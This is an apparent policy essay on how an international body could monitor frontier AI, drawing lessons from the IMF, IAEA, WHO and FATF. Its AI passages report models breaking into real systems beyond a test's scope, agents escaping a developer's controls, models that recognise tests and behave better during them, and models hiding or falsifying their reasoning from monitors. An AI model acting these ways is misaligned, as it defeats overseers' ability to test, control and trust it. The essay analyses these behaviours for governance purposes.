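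Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. No human team could have read that many, but a Claude model might miss the same kinds of behaviour in another Claude model that it would miss in itself.

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed another problem it had been late to notice, an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company changed a past risk rating as a result.

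An assessor who assumes that the developer knows best would therefore repeat the mistake the IMF made with the regulators. Outside review also has a more practical benefit. In the fourth incident, Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it had to prepare them for somebody else.

### Who learns of an incident, and when

Developers also choose when to disclose what they do know. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) began escaping OpenAI's controls in May and were hacking other companies by July. It says that OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and that a METR investigation in August showed the events had been much worse than this suggested. The writers are campaigners who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so their account is hardly neutral. The delay they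 describe is still a problem for any body that depends on voluntary disclosure.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Even a rich country with close ties to the United States waited about three months to learn of the breach.

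A company may have better reasons to be selective about what it discloses when a discovery is dangerous. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected.

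The secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing the methods could have helped criminals, but it also determined which countries could prepare. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards faster. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Countries that weren't briefed had only the public statement to rely on.

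The United States would be the most powerful member of an AI body, and in this case it was also the best informed. It could decide what other governments learned and when. The IMF had a milder version of this problem with American banking data. If an international body received such findings at the same time as the home government, it could warn every member in general terms without revealing the methods. It would have to keep the details secure.

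### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so an inspector with complete access could still get a flattering result. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected a test and reduced the car's pollution during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave this way in training without its developer intending it.

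Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Developers have tried to guard against hidden behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mills reports, citing unnamed sources, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

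Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would misbehave in 30% of situations like those in the tests. The inspector runs 20 tests, and the model behaves well in all of them.

| Share of tests a dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Inspector's new estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.02% |
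| 90% | 54% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

If a dangerous model cannot recognise tests, 20 good results are almost conclusive. If it recognises all of them, the results are worthless, and running 200 tests would not help. In the middle case, 200 tests would reduce the estimated chance of danger to about 0.06%, because the model would fail to recognise some of them. The inspector does not know which row applies. An inspector who assumed the top row when the model recognised every test would report a one in 5,000 chance of danger when it was still one in five.

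A model can also mistake reality for a test, or be wrongly told that it is in one. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error, the systems it broke into were real.

Inspectors can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic and by examining logs of models' ordinary work. An inspecting body would therefore need the right to see a developer's logs and to run its own tests. Even logs may be misleading if a model behaves well whenever it expects someone to read them.

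### What a body without access can warn about

Public evidence is enough for warnings about the whole industry. The UN panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel could reach that conclusion without inside access to any company, because published research and known incidents support it. But it did not name a developer or estimate a likelihood, and a candid warning would do both.

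Someone usually needs to have had access before they can give a more specific warning. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) summarises what happened. The institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

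Once the institute had published this finding, any scientific panel could repeat it and name the company, the model and the frequency. The panel still could not say how often Mythos 5 would do the same in ordinary use, because Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off for the test. The number of runs also mattered, because an institute that ran the test only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong, if the runs were independent.

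| Possible warning | Could a body without access give it? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards across the industry are falling behind AI's capabilities | Yes |
| Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of its test in nine of 43 runs | Only after the tester had published |
| A company's monitoring is weaker than its public report suggests | No, since the evidence is in withheld examples |
| A particular unreleased model is hard to contain | No, unless the developer or an insider provides the evidence |
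| A company has published too little to support its claim that its models are safe | Yes |

The last of these is the most underused. It names a company and needs no secret information, and a developer can answer it only by producing evidence. It is not a complete candid warning, because it can't show how likely or severe the harm would be. But it doesn't treat missing evidence as reassurance, which the IMF did with securitisation.

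The UN panel also says that governments need scientific evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. A monitoring body that waits for published proof will often be late, so it has to be willing to warn on incomplete evidence and say how incomplete it is.

### Where the comparison with the IMF breaks down

An AI body could easily repeat two of the IMF's mistakes, and more access to information would not correct either one. It could assume that developers are calm because they have seen better data, or it could treat a model's good test results as the IMF treated the banks' high profits.

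But outsiders had far more information in 2006 than they have about an unreleased AI model. Anyone could see house prices, household debt and banks' published accounts, and by 2008 the falling prices of mortgage securities showed investors' fears. A developer may be using an unreleased model every day while the public knows only that something like it exists.

AI also changes too fast for annual reviews like the IMF's to follow. The METR review of misalignment came out 97 days after the last date covered by Anthropic's report. An economist three months behind on house prices in 2006 would have missed little, but an AI assessor that far behind may be describing models the developer has already replaced.

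The IMF's evaluators could plausibly conclude that staff had enough data to worry about American banks but failed to interpret it. Anyone investigating a missed warning about an unreleased AI model might find that the assessors never had the evidence.

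## Compulsory assessment and the right to inspect

Assessors cannot warn about what they have not seen, so the obvious remedy is to require governments and developers to give them access. The IMF has examined powerful members' banks both with their consent and under such a requirement.

### What consent produced

Between 2004 and 2007 the IMF repeatedly asked the United States to undergo an FSAP, but the American authorities declined. They had the right to refuse because an FSAP was legally a form of technical assistance, as the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010) explains. Lamdany and colleagues call the refusal regrettable because an FSAP would have brought in more experienced financial experts, who might have followed up the risks listed in the *Global Financial Stability Report*.

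The United Kingdom agreed to be assessed, and its February 2006 follow-up suggests what the IMF might have written about the United States. IMF staff noticed several of the right problems: the banks' reliance on wholesale funding, worsening asset quality, rising subprime lending, and rapid growth in the market for passing on credit risk. They still concluded that mortgage lending posed no major direct threat to the banks and that the financial sector was "well regulated". Staff had more facts because of their access, but their judgement was as reassuring as the one they reached about the United States without an FSAP.

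Lamdany and colleagues found the same weakness in other rich countries' FSAPs from 2004 to 2008. Lack of candour seems to have been more of a problem there than in emerging markets, where some assessments were pointed and direct. They quote a 2009 IMF paper that attributed this to a possible "desire of team members to avoid conflict with national officials". The teams typically put the good news first, as other IMF reports do.

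The examinations also had gaps. Teams covered the risk of banks running short of cash, and the authorities' plans for handling a failed bank, less consistently in rich countries than in emerging markets. They did not routinely look at securitisation or short-term funding markets, where the crisis began. One assessment concluded that a country's financial system was "well positioned to absorb a significant fall in housing prices". The shocks in the stress tests were too mild, partly because officials were sensitive about severe ones, so governments could influence what the teams tested as well as how they worded their findings.

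A weak examination can do more harm than none. Anyone could find out that the United States had never been assessed under the IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), and could discount the IMF's optimism about the country accordingly. Britain had been assessed, and the result appeared to certify that its financial system was sound.

### From request to rule

On 21 September 2010, the Executive Board made these stability assessments a compulsory part of surveillance for 25 countries and territories with systemically important financial sectors, meaning sectors whose troubles could spread widely. The average gap between assessments had been six to seven years. The Board set a maximum of five, although a number of Directors wanted three. The Managing Director can encourage a member to have an assessment sooner, but the member can decline.

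The list has grown since. The IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021) describes how staff began in 2013 to map the links between countries' financial systems. They look at four networks: bank lending, debt holdings, shareholdings, and how closely stock markets move together. A country at the tightly connected core of any one network goes on the list. This added Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland, bringing the total to 29. In 2021 the Board lowered the threshold and expanded the list to 47, of which 32 face an assessment every five years and 15 every ten.

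This formula measures how far a crisis would spread, not how likely one is. In 2010, a few Directors asked for it to include vulnerability as well as size. Staff argued against this in 2021 because an FSAP takes a long time to prepare, the list would keep changing, and publicly calling a country high-risk could alarm the markets. The last reason is awkward for an institution whose job includes giving warnings. But the formula avoids the awkwardness that surrounded the Vulnerability Exercise, because a list based on size and connections can include the United States without anyone having to criticize it.

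But "mandatory" is a strong word for what the Board adopted. The decision says that it "does not impose new obligations on members", because they already had a duty to consult the IMF. Officials must make themselves available for discussions, but the text specifies no penalty if they refuse. The IMF's founding treaty does allow it to stop lending to a member that breaks its obligations, but that is little threat to a country that does not borrow. Checks on whether a country meets international regulatory standards also remain voluntary. The rule changed the default, so the IMF no longer has to persuade a government to take part, and one that stays away has to explain why.

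The decision also requires staff to evaluate the "source, probability, and potential impact of the main risks", which are three of the five parts of a candid warning. Staff can still meet this requirement with vague wording, but they can no longer say that they weren't asked to assess likelihood.

### What the IMF then told the United States

The first American FSAP came out in July 2010, two months before the rule. The United States had not taken part when the IMF asked, but after the crisis the G-20 countries committed to doing so, and it then went ahead out of embarrassment and under pressure from other governments. In that assessment, and again in 2015, IMF staff criticised the fragmented structure of American regulation and pointed to risks outside the banks.

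Staff carried out most of the third assessment in 2019. An annex to the IMF's *United States 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) lists the status of the assessment's recommendations. One was that regulators should "continue to use agency discretion actively" to make more firms plan for their own rescue or failure. In March 2023, several banks with more than $100 billion in assets failed after depositors withdrew their money. One regulator's guidelines on recovery planning had not covered banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, and the regulator extended the guidelines to them in 2024.

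IMF staff had therefore pointed in the right direction before the failures. But the words "continue to" made the advice sound like approval, and staff recommended a policy without warning that banks of this size were in danger. Another recommendation, on foreign banks' American branches, needed action by Congress, and the space for reporting progress on it is blank.

The 2026 report is plainer than the 2007 report. IMF staff complain that regulators cannot see enough of what happens outside the banks, and point to rising borrowing by hedge funds and life insurers. They want the same rules for every bank with $100 billion or more in assets. The Board advised caution about reducing banks' capital any further, while American regulators were proposing new capital rules. Alongside the report, the IMF published a statement by the Executive Director for the United States, who wrote that "we strongly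 disagree" with the staff's view that the administration's tax and tariff policies could increase poverty.

Even so, staff were blunter about government debt than about finance, where they described the risks as "moderate" overall. The change in tone is also hard to attribute to the compulsory rule, since IMF economists had learned from the crisis to worry about banks.

The rule has not guaranteed timely assessments either. The IMF published the 2019 assessment in August 2020, and in April 2026 the Board was still referring to an "upcoming FSAP". The nominally five-year deadline falls at the first Article IV consultation due after the fifth anniversary.

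### How well the rule has worked

In 2019 the IMF's evaluation office reviewed financial surveillance again. According to the IMF's summary, it found that FSAPs analysed countries' financial sectors in more depth than Article IV consultations did, but were too infrequent to catch risks that change quickly. In a background study, Gerard Caprio counted how often Article IV reports referred to FSAP findings. The references rose sharply in the year of an FSAP and fell sharply the year after, partly because the analysis had gone out of date. The evaluators wanted the IMF to integrate the two kinds of review better and to base the frequency of FSAPs more on risk. They also found that spending on financial surveillance was still roughly at its pre-crisis level.

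Access is now much better. Nearly all national authorities share confidential supervisory data for the IMF's stress tests of banks. When an authority refuses, IMF teams have sometimes given its officials the code to run the analysis themselves. This keeps the data confidential, but the team has to trust that the officials used the right data.

The evidence on candour is weaker. In a 2019 survey, about 90% of national authorities called the recommendations candid. This is a poor test, because the authorities were rating assessments of themselves and might have given an unwelcome report a lower score. They also rated their own response more favourably than IMF staff did. Only 3% said that they had mostly not implemented the recommendations, compared with 10% of the IMF economists who led work on the countries.

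Countries on the compulsory list implemented slightly fewer recommendations than others, and most often cited technical disagreement as the reason. They may have been right in some cases, since they have many experts of their own. But a smaller country is less able to tell the IMF that it has misunderstood the subject.

### Nuclear inspectors and the states they may not inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a firmer right of access than the IMF. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each of these countries declares what uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operators' records, measure and sample the material, and install seals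 and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

Such checks can miss whatever falls outside their scope. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly trying to build a bomb. The IAEA later drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

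Inspectors can learn as much from a refusal as from a visit. In 1992 the inspectors' samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The IAEA demanded access to two more sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the board reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors could warn everyone that the official account was wrong, even though they could not say how much plutonium was missing.

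The treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) to accept any inspections. All five have volunteered some civilian sites, partly to answer complaints that inspections put everyone else's nuclear industry at a disadvantage. The United States excludes anything of direct national security significance, and the IAEA inspects only a few of the sites on offer. The exemption makes some sense because safeguards exist to reveal whether a country is secretly making weapons, and these five make them openly. A similar exemption for AI would be disastrous, because the countries most likely to demand it are the ones with the most dangerous models.

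The IAEA has nonetheless contradicted its most powerful member. In early 2003, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. It cited aluminium tubes that could be used to enrich uranium, and attempts to buy uranium in Africa. On 7 March, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. He said the tubes were probably for rockets, and that inspectors had found no plausible sign of a revived programme in 218 inspections at 141 sites. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began within two weeks. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

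This is the strongest example supporting a right to inspect. The findings were specific, public and timely, and they angered the United States, which paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. The US government later tried to prevent ElBaradei's reappointment, but found too little support.

But the IAEA was contradicting the United States about Iraq, a much weaker country that had just accepted unusually intrusive inspections under threat of war. It was not reporting on anything inside the United States. France, Russia and other powerful members also opposed the invasion, so the inspectors had allies. An AI body that found a serious fault in an American company's model would be in a harder position, unless other members it depended on were willing to defend it.

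### The World Health Organization and China

The World Health Organization (WHO) needs a government's consent to send investigators into its country. The International Health Regulations of 2005 require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak that may be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask the government about reports from other sources, and can sometimes share what it knows if the government will not cooperate.

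When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, the WHO therefore depended on China for case data and permission to visit. In January 2020 it publicly praised China's openness. During the same weeks, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press, its officials were complaining in private that China was not sharing enough information. Other governments heard only the praise. The officials may have judged that they would lose the little access they had if they criticized China publicly.

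The search for the origin of the virus had the same problem. China agreed the terms of a joint study, and Chinese and foreign experts wrote the report together. The report, published in March 2021, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, immediately said that this possibility needed more investigation and that the team had had trouble getting raw data. He was candid about the missing evidence, but only after the visit was over. That July, he proposed a second phase with audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected the plan.

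An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January 2020, about a week earlier than it did. The panel thought the regulations slowed the WHO more than they helped it act, and recommended giving it the power to visit outbreak sites at short notice. It also found that many governments had wasted February 2020 after the WHO declared the emergency, so better access in Wuhan would not have prevented every delay. Member states amended the regulations in 2024 but did not give the WHO a right to enter a country without its consent.

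The WHO had been blunter during the SARS outbreak of 2003, when it had fewer powers. The older regulations did not cover the disease, but the director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, still publicly criticised China for not letting experts in sooner, and the organisation advised travellers to avoid parts of the country. The difference may be partly because China was less powerful then, and partly because of who led the WHO.

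### Who writes the rule

In all three organisations, the states that most need watching helped to decide how closely anyone could watch them.

| Body | What its rule requires | Position of the most powerful states | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | A financial stability assessment every five or ten years for 47 countries and territories | On the list, under terms that their own Directors approved | The decision states no penalty |
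| IAEA | Declarations and inspections in countries without nuclear weapons | Five are exempt and volunteer some sites | A report to the Security Council, where the same five have vetoes |
| WHO | Prompt notice of dangerous outbreaks | The same duty as everyone else, but no duty to admit investigators | The WHO may tell other countries what it knows |

A stricter rule does not solve this, because powerful states can refuse to join. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and one concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The non-proliferation treaty succeeded two decades later because both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other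 and wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. The treaty also exempted both of them from its inspections.

Founders of an AI body must therefore choose between a rule that exempts the United States and China, which might be adopted but would miss most of the danger, and a rule that binds both, which might never take effect. According to the study Hatz cites on the Baruch Plan, the major powers are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

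Powerful states have accepted intrusive inspections when they were mutual. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited the other side's bases, sometimes at short notice. Each government accepted the visits because it wanted to see what the other was doing. American and Chinese leaders might accept AI inspections for the same reason. But the missile inspectors worked for the rival government, which gave them a strong reason to report violations. The treaty also gave no third country a right to their findings, so an international body would have to obtain that right separately.

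### What a rule for frontier developers would have to specify

Many writers have suggested an "IAEA for AI", but the name does not settle what would oblige a company to open its doors, or when. A usable rule might read like this invented one:

> A developer that trains a model with more than the set amount of computing power must admit inspectors before it first uses the model internally, and at least every three months after that. Inspectors choose the tests and may read logs of the model's ordinary work. If a developer or government withholds anything, the body will publish what it asked for, the date and the reason given.

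The trigger should be something inspectors can check without relying on the developer's word. Computing power is one candidate, because large numbers of advanced chips are hard to hide. Several works that Hatz reviews compare chips to the uranium and plutonium that the IAEA tracks. The computing power a company uses for one model is harder to verify, since the work is digital and the company could split it between sites. Developers may also learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, so the body would have to revise the threshold much more often than the IMF, which reviews its list every five years.

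The trigger for an inspection also has to come before public release, because a company could otherwise use a dangerous model internally for months without being inspected. The body should also adapt the IMF's formula by choosing developers according to how much harm their models could do, so that an inspection implies no accusation. It could still add inspections after an incident.

A fixed interval suits banks better than AI. If a developer finished a major new model every four months, an inspector who came every five years would see one model in 15, and one who came every year would see one in three. Tying inspections to each new model avoids this, but the calendar limit is still necessary because a company can change an existing model's tools, safeguards or uses without training a new one.

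Iraq's secret programme is the clearest warning about limiting the scope of inspections. If developers choose which models and records to declare, inspectors can work carefully and still miss the danger entirely. Inspectors need to be able to ask for undeclared models and logs, and to set severe tests even when officials find them embarrassing. Because companies have secrets to protect, inspectors could sometimes send their tests to run on the developer's computers, as IMF teams have done with officials' data. They would then need a way to confirm which model was tested.

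Governments will insist on an exemption for national security, and some of the work it covers will deserve one. But an unlimited exemption would let a government avoid inspection by calling almost any advanced model a matter of national security. The rule could require the government to disclose how many models it has withheld and which kinds of risk the inspectors could not examine. Readers of the body's reports would then know how much of the country's AI its reassurances covered.

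The consequence of refusing inspection matters most for the companies and countries that have least to fear from an international body, because fines and loss of membership might not deter them. But if inspection is compulsory, refusal can itself be a warning. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious hidden problem and that their developers always refuse inspection. If inspections are voluntary, the developers of half the 80 sound models might refuse too, to save money or protect secrets. Only a third of the 60 refusals would then involve a model with a serious problem. If inspections are compulsory and only 5% of the sound models' developers refuse, the share rises to 20 out of 24, or 83%.

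Customers, insurers and other governments could act on that figure even if the body had no power to punish. The calculation fails if a powerful government orders all its companies to refuse on principle, because nobody could then infer anything about a particular model from a refusal. The body could still report that it had examined none of that country's models and could not call them safe.

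## Who writes, approves and pays for the warning

Inspectors who find a danger still have to get the finding published. In 2007 IMF staff told Swiss officials about the weaknesses at UBS and Credit Suisse, but the warning in the Article IV report was milder. Rules about who writes, approves and pays for a report can prevent some of this softening, though each rule has drawbacks.

### Advice the IMF had heard before

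In 2011, Lamdany and colleagues gave the IMF five general recommendations, which were to welcome dissent, encourage staff to "speak truth to power", connect its analysis of banks with its analysis of the wider economy, get its departments to cooperate, and give members one clear message about global risks.

Earlier reviews had found most of these problems. Reviewers complained in 1995 and 1999 that staff were not frank enough. The Lipsky Report of 2001 found only weak links between the IMF's work on capital markets and its work on individual countries, and blamed "natural institutional inertia". In 2005 the McDonough review noted that few IMF staff read the *Global Financial Stability Report*. A year later the IEO criticised the IMF's global monitoring for "too many products, too little focus".

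In 2006, the IEO also proposed that managers tell the Executive Board which countries most needed an FSAP, whether or not those countries had volunteered. This might have made a difference, because the United States was declining an FSAP at the time. Managers would have had to either name it or explain why the world's largest financial system was not a priority.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that the evaluation's outside advisers were frustrated that the IMF had received so much of the same advice before. The Board now gets regular progress reports, including the IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025), which it received in November 2025. These reports cover only recommendations the Board has endorsed, so they cannot revive one that Directors disliked.

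| What the evaluators suggested in 2011 | What the IMF did |
|---|---|
| Compulsory examination of the most important financial sectors | Adopted it in September 2010, before the evaluation came out, and later added more countries |
| Closer links between country reports and global reports | Decided in 2012 that staff must assess how each member's policies affect other countries |
| One clear message on global risks, perhaps in a single report | Kept the flagship reports separate |
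| A unit that studies unlikely disasters | Continued its Early Warning Exercise, a confidential briefing for ministers that it already ran |
| Minority views in the Board's summings up | Still uses set terms such as "a few" and names no Director |
| Staff reports issued without the Board's endorsement | Still takes the reports to the Board for discussion |

The IMF adopted the proposed changes that gave staff more to analyse, but mostly did not adopt those that would have reduced governments' control over the text.

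Staff also began to include a table in country reports that gave the likelihood and impact of each risk. In many reports from the 2010s, a footnote defined a "low" likelihood as below 10%, "medium" as 10 to 30% and "high" as 30 to 50%. Anything above 50% belonged in the main forecast. The table was an improvement on the unranked lists of 2004 to 2007, but it usually appeared in an annex, where a minister might never see it.

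### Reports without the Board's approval

Staff who know that governments will discuss their report have a reason to write something those governments can accept. Lamdany and colleagues therefore suggested that the IMF consider issuing staff reports without Board endorsement and letting member governments review them afterwards.

The IMF would probably lose little if its Board stopped commenting on country reviews. Nearly all the national officials whom the evaluators interviewed thought the Board added minimal value to these reviews. Its comments came months after the staff's visit and mostly repeated the staff report.

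But it might not gain much either, because most of the softening the evaluators described happened before Directors saw a draft. Mühleisen likewise blames the IMF's internal clearance process for softening reports on large economies.

Endorsement can also help, because a warning that 25 Directors have accepted is harder to dismiss than the opinion of a few economists. As a compromise, staff could publish under their own names on a fixed date, with the government's objections printed alongside. The IMF came close to this in 2026, when it published the American Director's disagreement about taxes and tariffs together with the staff report. Readers could see both positions, and staff did not have to merge them into one vague paragraph.

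### How the Financial Action Task Force marked down the United States

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from member governments evaluate one another's countries, and the members approve the results. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest possible marks on company ownership, even though this arrangement seems likely to encourage deference.

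Criminals can hide money in a company if nobody has to record its beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United States* (2016) called the authorities' lack of timely access to this information "one of the fundamental gaps" in the American system.

The FATF rates a country's laws and, separately, how well they work. FATF's *Follow Up Report United States March 2020* (2020) lists the United States as "non-compliant" for its laws on company ownership. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) lists the country's effectiveness in this area as "low", the only low rating among its 11 effectiveness ratings.

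Like IMF staff, the evaluators put the good news first, opening with the finding that the American system was "well developed and robust". The US Department of Justice's *Financial Action Task Force Report Recognizes US Anti-Money Laundering* also stressed the positive, calling the country's four high ratings unprecedented, but it had to acknowledge the low one. A ratings table requires assessors to rate every item, so they can't hide a criticism in it as easily as in a long paragraph.

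The United States took years to respond. In January 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to report their owners to the government. The act took effect in January 2024, and that March the FATF raised the country's legal rating from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

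The American government then largely undid the reform. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. WealthBriefingAsia reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described the law as now limited to foreign entities. A new team of evaluators visited in March 2026, according to FATF (2026).

The FATF's evaluation of the United States came out around the beginning of December. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, reports that the rating for ownership transparency was again "low", and that the FATF placed the country in enhanced follow-up, its closer form of monitoring. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that the evaluators also criticised weak regulation of professionals outside finance. In 2016 they had named lawyers, accountants and estate agents. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system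 vulnerable to criminals*, also describes the United States as falling short.

The FATF therefore criticised its most powerful member twice in ten years for the same fault, but its influence did not last. The 2024 upgrade also shows a weakness of ratings, because the FATF gave it for a new law before anyone had tested whether the law worked. For more than a year after the Treasury's exemption, the latest published rating was better than the facts justified.

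The FATF can be candid more easily than the IMF because its members agree on the standards in advance, and a low mark for company ownership is unlikely to start a bank run. The United States also did well on most other measures, which made the criticism easier to accept. Ratings can still attract pressure, as China's place in the World Bank's *Doing Business* did. An AI body would have the most difficulty with the standards, because experts do not yet agree on how to measure whether a company can control its models.

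### The warning from the central banks' own bank

Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements, so its economists had good reason to be polite about central banks, including the Federal Reserve. They still criticised the prevailing approach to monetary policy.

Claudio Borio and William White argued at the Jackson Hole conference in 2003, two years before Rajan spoke there, that low inflation could hide a dangerous rise in debt and asset prices, so central banks might sometimes need to raise interest rates even when inflation was under control. In its annual report of June 2007, the BIS pointed out that almost nobody had foreseen the Great Depression or the Asian crises of the 1990s, and that each had followed a period of strong growth and low inflation.

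The audience was very well placed to act, but the officials whom Lamdany and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers typically did not heed White and the few others with grave concerns. Regulators began using the BIS economists' measure of excessive credit only after the crisis, to help decide when banks should build up extra capital.

The BIS did not regularly publish reviews of each country, so its economists could criticise a way of thinking without telling any government that its banks were unsafe. This probably made it easier for them to be candid, but it also let every government assume that the warning was about somebody else. The economists warned early and explained the mechanism well, but they did not give a likelihood or identify the institutions in danger.

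The BIS case casts doubt on inviting outside critics, one of the most popular remedies for groupthink. Lamdany and colleagues wanted eminent outsiders to join Board or management discussions regularly. But a critic's presence at a meeting does not oblige anyone to reconsider. Central bankers already knew White's views and had decided they were wrong.

Requiring the monitoring body to reply to its critics would work better. It could publish the best outside objection to its main message, with its reasons for disagreeing. If the body turned out to be wrong, readers could see which of its reasons was mistaken. Managers might pick agreeable critics if the choice were theirs. Letting a different outside institution choose the critics each year would reduce that risk, though the body would sometimes have to publish a bad argument.

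### A unit for unlikely disasters

Lamdany and colleagues also proposed a separate risk unit that would report directly to the IMF's managers. It would imagine what could go badly wrong in the most important economies and hold regular seminars for the Board. As a cheaper alternative, the advisers suggested that the IMF form temporary groups of insiders and outsiders to work on particular dangers.

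A permanent unit can build expertise and remember past mistakes. But other departments may leave it to look for risks and carry on as before, much as many country economists seldom used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Temporary groups bring fresher views, but after they disband there may be nobody to follow up on their findings.

The most useful part of the evaluators' proposal was therefore a modest requirement that the unit also report on whether the IMF's country and global reports had taken proper account of its analysis. If an economist ignored a warning about mortgage securities, the Board would at least find out.

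Including minority views could also make disagreement visible. The evaluators wanted the Board's summings up to reflect them better, and some advisers wanted contrarian views in the flagship reports. The advisers also saw a danger in merging those reports, because a single clear message might leave less room for disagreement.

A powerful government could abuse this space, though. American experts might attach a dissent to every finding about an American developer, and Chinese experts might do the same for a Chinese one. The body could limit such abuse by requiring dissenters to sign their names, disclose their employers and identify the evidence they dispute.

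### Protecting the people who write the warning

Staff will be more willing to warn about powerful members if they expect to be punished less for it. The 2011 evaluation of the IMF recommended that managers and the Board support well-founded analysis even when a government rejected it. It also recommended that an outside consultant regularly survey staff on whether they felt able to challenge governments and the IMF's own views, and report the results to the Board.

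Fifteen years later, Mühleisen was still asking for something similar. He wants regular surveys of staff, perhaps run by the IMF's Risk Office, on whether they think their messages reach the Board and the public without being substantially weakened. An outside consultant would be better than an internal office, because staff who distrust their managers may not confide in a colleague.

Surveys reveal that staff are afraid, but the surveys do not protect anyone. A stronger rule would let analysts send the Board a signed note whenever a manager removes a significant finding. The manager might be right to remove it, since some alarming findings are the result of bad work. But the manager would still have to give a reason, and investigators could later tell whether staff had missed a danger or a manager had deleted the finding about it.

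The length of a posting also affects how candid staff are. IMF staff told the evaluators that they felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first visit to a country with a complex financial system, and the IMF moved people often. Longer postings would give staff more confidence, but also more time to adopt the views of the officials they deal with. An AI body that borrowed experts from developers would have a further problem, because a researcher who expects to return to a company in two years has a reason to soften any criticism of it.

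### Money and terms of office

A body funded by voluntary contributions has to please its donors every year. The WHO has long been funded mostly this way, and donors have tied much of the money to projects they chose. The usual alternative is assessed funding, in which each member owes a share set by a formula.

An AI monitoring body's budget would depend on its largest members actually paying their dues. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, after the other members admitted Palestine. American law required the cut, and UNESCO lost about 22% of its regular budget. An AI body could prepare by keeping a reserve. If its largest member paid a quarter of the annual budget, a reserve equal to half of one year's budget would replace that member's contributions for two years. Persuading governments to fund the reserve in advance would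 be difficult.

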